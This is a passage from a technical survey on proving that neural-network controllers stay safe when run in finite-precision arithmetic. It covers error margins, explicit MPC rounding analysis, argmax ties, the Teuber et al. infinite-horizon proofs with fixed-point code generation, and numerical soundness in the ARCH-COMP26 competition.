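where E₁ bounds the extraction error and E₂ the execution error over the whole safe set. Let the margin m be the largest control error that the proof about the partition tolerates at every state in the set. If

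m > E₁ + E₂,

the running network also keeps the system in the set at every step, and therefore forever.

In the earlier examples, assigning inputs to a neighbouring region caused an error of at most 2e-4 with ordinary weights, and the rounding bound for three layers in single precision was 8.1e-4. Their sum is about 1e-3, roughly 1/500 of the first controller's margin. For the second controller, no finite precision is enough in general. If the controller reads the state with a sensor error of up to s, the error bound also needs a term Ls, where L is the ideal network's Lipschitz constant.

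The rule assumes that the partition covers the safe set. Where the partition has a gap, p does not exist and no margin can compensate. Extracting the partition exactly makes E₁ zero, so the margin only has to exceed the execution error.

A program can compute m from the partition. Let the safe set have rows hᵢ·x ≤ kᵢ, let the plant be x⁺ = Ax + Bu, and let u = Fx + c on a region. If each control component is off by at most ε, the left side of row i rises by at most ε‖Bᵀhᵢ‖₁, where ‖·‖₁ adds up the absolute values of the entries. The margin is therefore the smallest value, over all regions and rows, of

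(kᵢ − max hᵢ·((A + BF)x + Bc)) / ‖Bᵀhᵢ‖₁,

where the maximum runs over the part of the region inside the safe set. Rows with Bᵀhᵢ = 0 only need a non-negative numerator, because the control error cannot affect them in one step. Each maximum is a linear program, and certified multipliers turn the solver's answer into a safe upper bound. For the two scalar controllers, the formula gives (1 − 0.5)/1 = 0.5 and (1 − 1)/1 = 0.

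#### Experience with explicit MPC

Control engineers dealt with this problem before neural controllers became common. Model predictive control (MPC) chooses each input by solving an optimisation problem. For linear systems, explicit MPC does this optimisation in advance and stores the solution as polyhedra with one affine map each, which is also the form of a partition extracted from a ReLU network.

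Small microcontrollers store these data with few bits, so rounding can move a state into the wrong region. *Explicit model predictive control accuracy analysis* (Knyazev, Zhu and Di Cairano, 2015) bounds the resulting control error. Because the controller is continuous, the error from using the wrong region is at most the distance to the boundary times the change in slope across it. Rounding the state and the stored map adds a second term to the bound.

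One test of the bounds used a system with two state variables and inputs between −1 and 1. With five bits after the binary point, the largest error at random states was about 0.1, roughly three times the rounding step. Nine bits reduced it to about 0.02. At states close to certain boundaries, the error with five bits reached 0.15. Random states therefore understated the worst case, just as random inputs tend to miss slivers. At other boundaries the error stayed below 1e-4 because the slopes on both sides were almost zero.

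Knyazev and colleagues go only as far as the control error. Suardi, Longo and colleagues, in *Explicit MPC*, treat the controller's arithmetic error as a disturbance and tighten the constraints to allow for it. *Safety and Security* (2026) gives a similar guarantee when both the measured state and the control input carry rounding errors. A neural network can also replace the predictive controller. *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* (2026) certifies a bound on the difference between the two and designs the predictive controller to tolerate that difference, so that safety and invariance also hold for the network.

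Rounding error at low precision can exceed any margin. In a simulation in *Precision Switching Schedule for Efficient Control Implementations* (2026), a controller running entirely in 16-bit floating point accumulated so much rounding error within 800 steps that its computed cost was "not a number". A schedule that switched between 16 and 32 bits performed almost optimally and took 26.5% less time on average than using 32 bits throughout.

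### When the command is one of several actions

The margin rule assumes that a small error in the network causes a small error in the command. This assumption fails when the network computes a score for each action and the controller picks the action with the highest score. Near a tie, an arbitrarily small error in the scores can change which action is picked, and the command then changes by the full difference between the two actions.

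Suppose the plant x⁺ = 1.2x + u must stay in [−1, 1], and u can only be −0.5, 0 or 0.5. The controller chooses −0.5 when x is above a threshold t, 0.5 when x is below −t, and 0 otherwise. Choosing 0 is safe when |x| ≤ 5/6, and choosing −0.5 is safe for every x from −5/12 to 1. If t = 0.5, choosing the wrong one of these two actions at the threshold is harmless, because they lead from 0.5 to 0.6 and 0.1, both well inside the interval. If t = 5/6, the ideal controller is still safe, but if rounding makes the implemented controller choose 0 just above the threshold, the next state exceeds 1.

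The remedy is to prove safety for every action that the running network might choose. If each score is off by at most E, action a can win only if its score in the verified partition satisfies

sₐ(x) ≥ s_b(x) − 2E for every other action b.

The scores are affine on each region, so these conditions are linear. For each action, the program adds them to the region's inequalities and checks the next states for that action. The sets for neighbouring actions then overlap in a band around each tie, and both actions must be safe there.

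The width of the band depends on how quickly the scores separate. With t = 0.5 and E = 0.001, the band extends 0.002 past the threshold when the score difference has slope 1. With a slope of 0.01 it extends 0.2, so choosing 0 must be safe up to x = 0.7, where it leads to 0.84. With a slope of 0.004 the band reaches x = 1, where choosing 0 leads to 1.2, and the proof fails. A network whose scores separate slowly can therefore be unverifiable even if its arithmetic is accurate.

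A decision tree whose leaves name actions needs the same treatment. If rounding can change the value computed in a test by up to τ, the verifier must loosen every inequality on a leaf's path by τ before checking the leaf's action. Rounding in two successive tests may even lead the running tree to a phantom leaf, whose inequalities contradict each other in exact arithmetic, and the action there may be unsafe. This is another reason for a builder to remove a pruned leaf's test along with the leaf.

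### Infinite-horizon proofs for finite-precision networks

*Of Good Demons and Bad Angels* (Teuber, Lohar and Beckert, 2025) applies these ideas to proofs that hold for unlimited time. It builds on VerSAILLE, a method for ideal networks from *Provably Safe Neural Network Controllers via Differential Dynamic Logic* (2024). Differential dynamic logic is a formal language for systems that combine computer programs with physical motion.

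VerSAILLE starts with a control envelope, which specifies the actions allowed in each state, and a proof that the system stays safe as long as the controller takes only those actions. The proof supplies an invariant set, and a verifier then only has to show that the network chooses an allowed action at every state in that set. This condition concerns a single step, but it guarantees safety forever because the system never leaves the set.

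#### The game between Demon and Angel

Teuber and colleagues add bounded errors before and after the controller, which can represent sensor error, rounding and imprecise actuators. They model this as a game in which Demon chooses the control action and Angel then chooses the errors to cause as much harm as possible. An envelope is robust if Demon can always keep the system safe. It is enough that every state in the invariant set has an allowed action that remains allowed after any error.

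Their example is a robot at distance p from a wall, which sets its speed v towards the wall once per cycle of at most T seconds. If the robot can only move forwards, the envelope allows any speed with 0 ≤ v and Tv ≤ p. At the wall only v = 0 is safe, so any positive error causes a collision. Braking earlier does not help, because small forward errors can still bring the robot to the wall over many cycles. Like the controller u = −0.2x, this envelope has no margin, so no network can pass the check. If the robot can also reverse, the envelope is robust to speed errors of up to half the maximum speed.

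A robust envelope is necessary, but the network must also choose an action that leaves enough room. The example controller is v = M − 100/(p + 10). The proof without errors uses M = 10, which gives a speed of exactly 0 at the wall. The proof with errors uses a cycle time of one second and M = 9.5, which makes the robot back away at 0.5 when it reaches the wall. If the sensor there reads 0.25 too far and the actuator adds 0.25 to the speed, the controller commands −0.256 and the robot moves at −0.006, barely away from the wall.

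#### From the margin to working code

The tool Daisy looks for a fixed-point implementation that stays within the error the proof allows. Fixed-point arithmetic uses integers with an implied binary point. For the robot, a 32-bit version had a worst-case error of 5.37e-6 and took 68 machine cycles. Since the proof allows an error of 0.25, 17 bits or fewer were enough, and the time fell to 30 cycles.

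The larger case studies cover cruise control, which keeps a car at a safe distance behind another, and a system that advises pilots on climbing or descending to avoid collisions. The continuous cruise controller has 256 ReLUs and more than 12,000 parameters. Each collision-avoidance network has six layers of 45 ReLUs.

| Network | Proof without errors | Proof with errors | Code generation |
|---|---|---|---|
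| Cruise control, continuous command | 2.02 min | 9.3 min | 1.53 h |
| Cruise control, three actions | 59 s | 1 min | 2.01 h |
| Collision avoidance, "do not climb" | 18.92 min | 27.45 min | 1.73 h |
| Collision avoidance, "do not descend" | 15.75 min | 19.1 min | 1.82 h |

The continuous cruise controller exposed a flaw in an envelope that earlier work had proved safe. The envelope assumed that the car would brake at exactly its maximum rate in an emergency, so any shortfall could cause a collision. Teuber and colleagues revised the envelope and proved safety for acceleration errors of up to 1.0. Even with this generous limit, the generated code needed 31- and 32-bit numbers, probably because the worst-case analysis is cautious. The limit covers rounding and imprecise brakes together, so an engineer who expects both must divide it between them.

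The other cruise controller chooses between braking, holding speed and accelerating. Errors always change its choice for some inputs near a tie between actions, so Teuber and colleagues check where the choice changes and whether the controller is still safe there. They proved it safe for errors of up to 0.01. The collision-avoidance networks also choose between separate actions and needed 42-bit numbers in a uniform format. The full set of networks is unsafe even in exact arithmetic, so the proofs cover only two of them.

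Teuber and colleagues conclude that allowing for errors adds no significant overhead. This conclusion fits three of the networks better than it fits the continuous cruise controller, whose proof took 4.6 times as long. The earlier *Toward Precision-Aware Safe Neural-Controlled Cyber–Physical Systems* also accounts for fixed-point errors, but according to Teuber and colleagues its guarantees cover only a limited time.

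#### What the guarantee rests on

The method needs a correct model of the plant and an envelope already proved safe. The robustness test can also fail for a robust envelope, because it may find a problem at a state the system never reaches. A stronger invariant that excludes this state may resolve the failure.

The most important assumption for exact partitions is that the verifier is sound for the ideal network. Teuber and colleagues use a tool that relies partly on nnenum, which gave incorrect results in the 2026 verification competition. Even a proof that allows for execution error can fail if the verifier missed an unsafe state. A complete proof therefore also needs certificates for the verifier's answers, or a partition that passes the exact checks described earlier.

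### Numerical soundness in the 2026 ARCH competition

ARCH-COMP is an annual comparison of tools that verify systems with continuous motion, with one category for neural-network controllers. In *ARCH-COMP26 Category Report*, Sasaki, Wooding and colleagues (2026) describe four tools and twelve benchmarks, but they do not discuss rounding in the running network or the tolerances of linear-program solvers.

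A few passages come close to addressing this question. CORA confirms a suspected violation with a set-based calculation because ordinary simulations are not sound. JuliaReach uses interval arithmetic for the plant. At each step of the collision-avoidance benchmark, CROWN-Reach checks that only one advisory is possible. This check also rules out ties in the running network if the score bounds include that network's rounding error.

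One benchmark, a model of a small vehicle, already includes this kind of margin because it adds a disturbance of up to 1e-4 to the first control output. A proof that allows this disturbance to vary freely also covers rounding errors of up to 1e-4 in that output, but not in the second one. JuliaReach treats the disturbance as an unknown constant, so its proof covers a fixed offset but not rounding errors that change from step to step.

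Differences between models can matter more than rounding. The benchmarks specify controllers that update their output at fixed intervals, but the tool immrax models the updates as continuous. For a single pendulum, the other three tools proved that the controller meets its specification, while immrax found a violation. Computing the network's partition exactly would not reconcile these results, because the tools verified different closed-loop systems.
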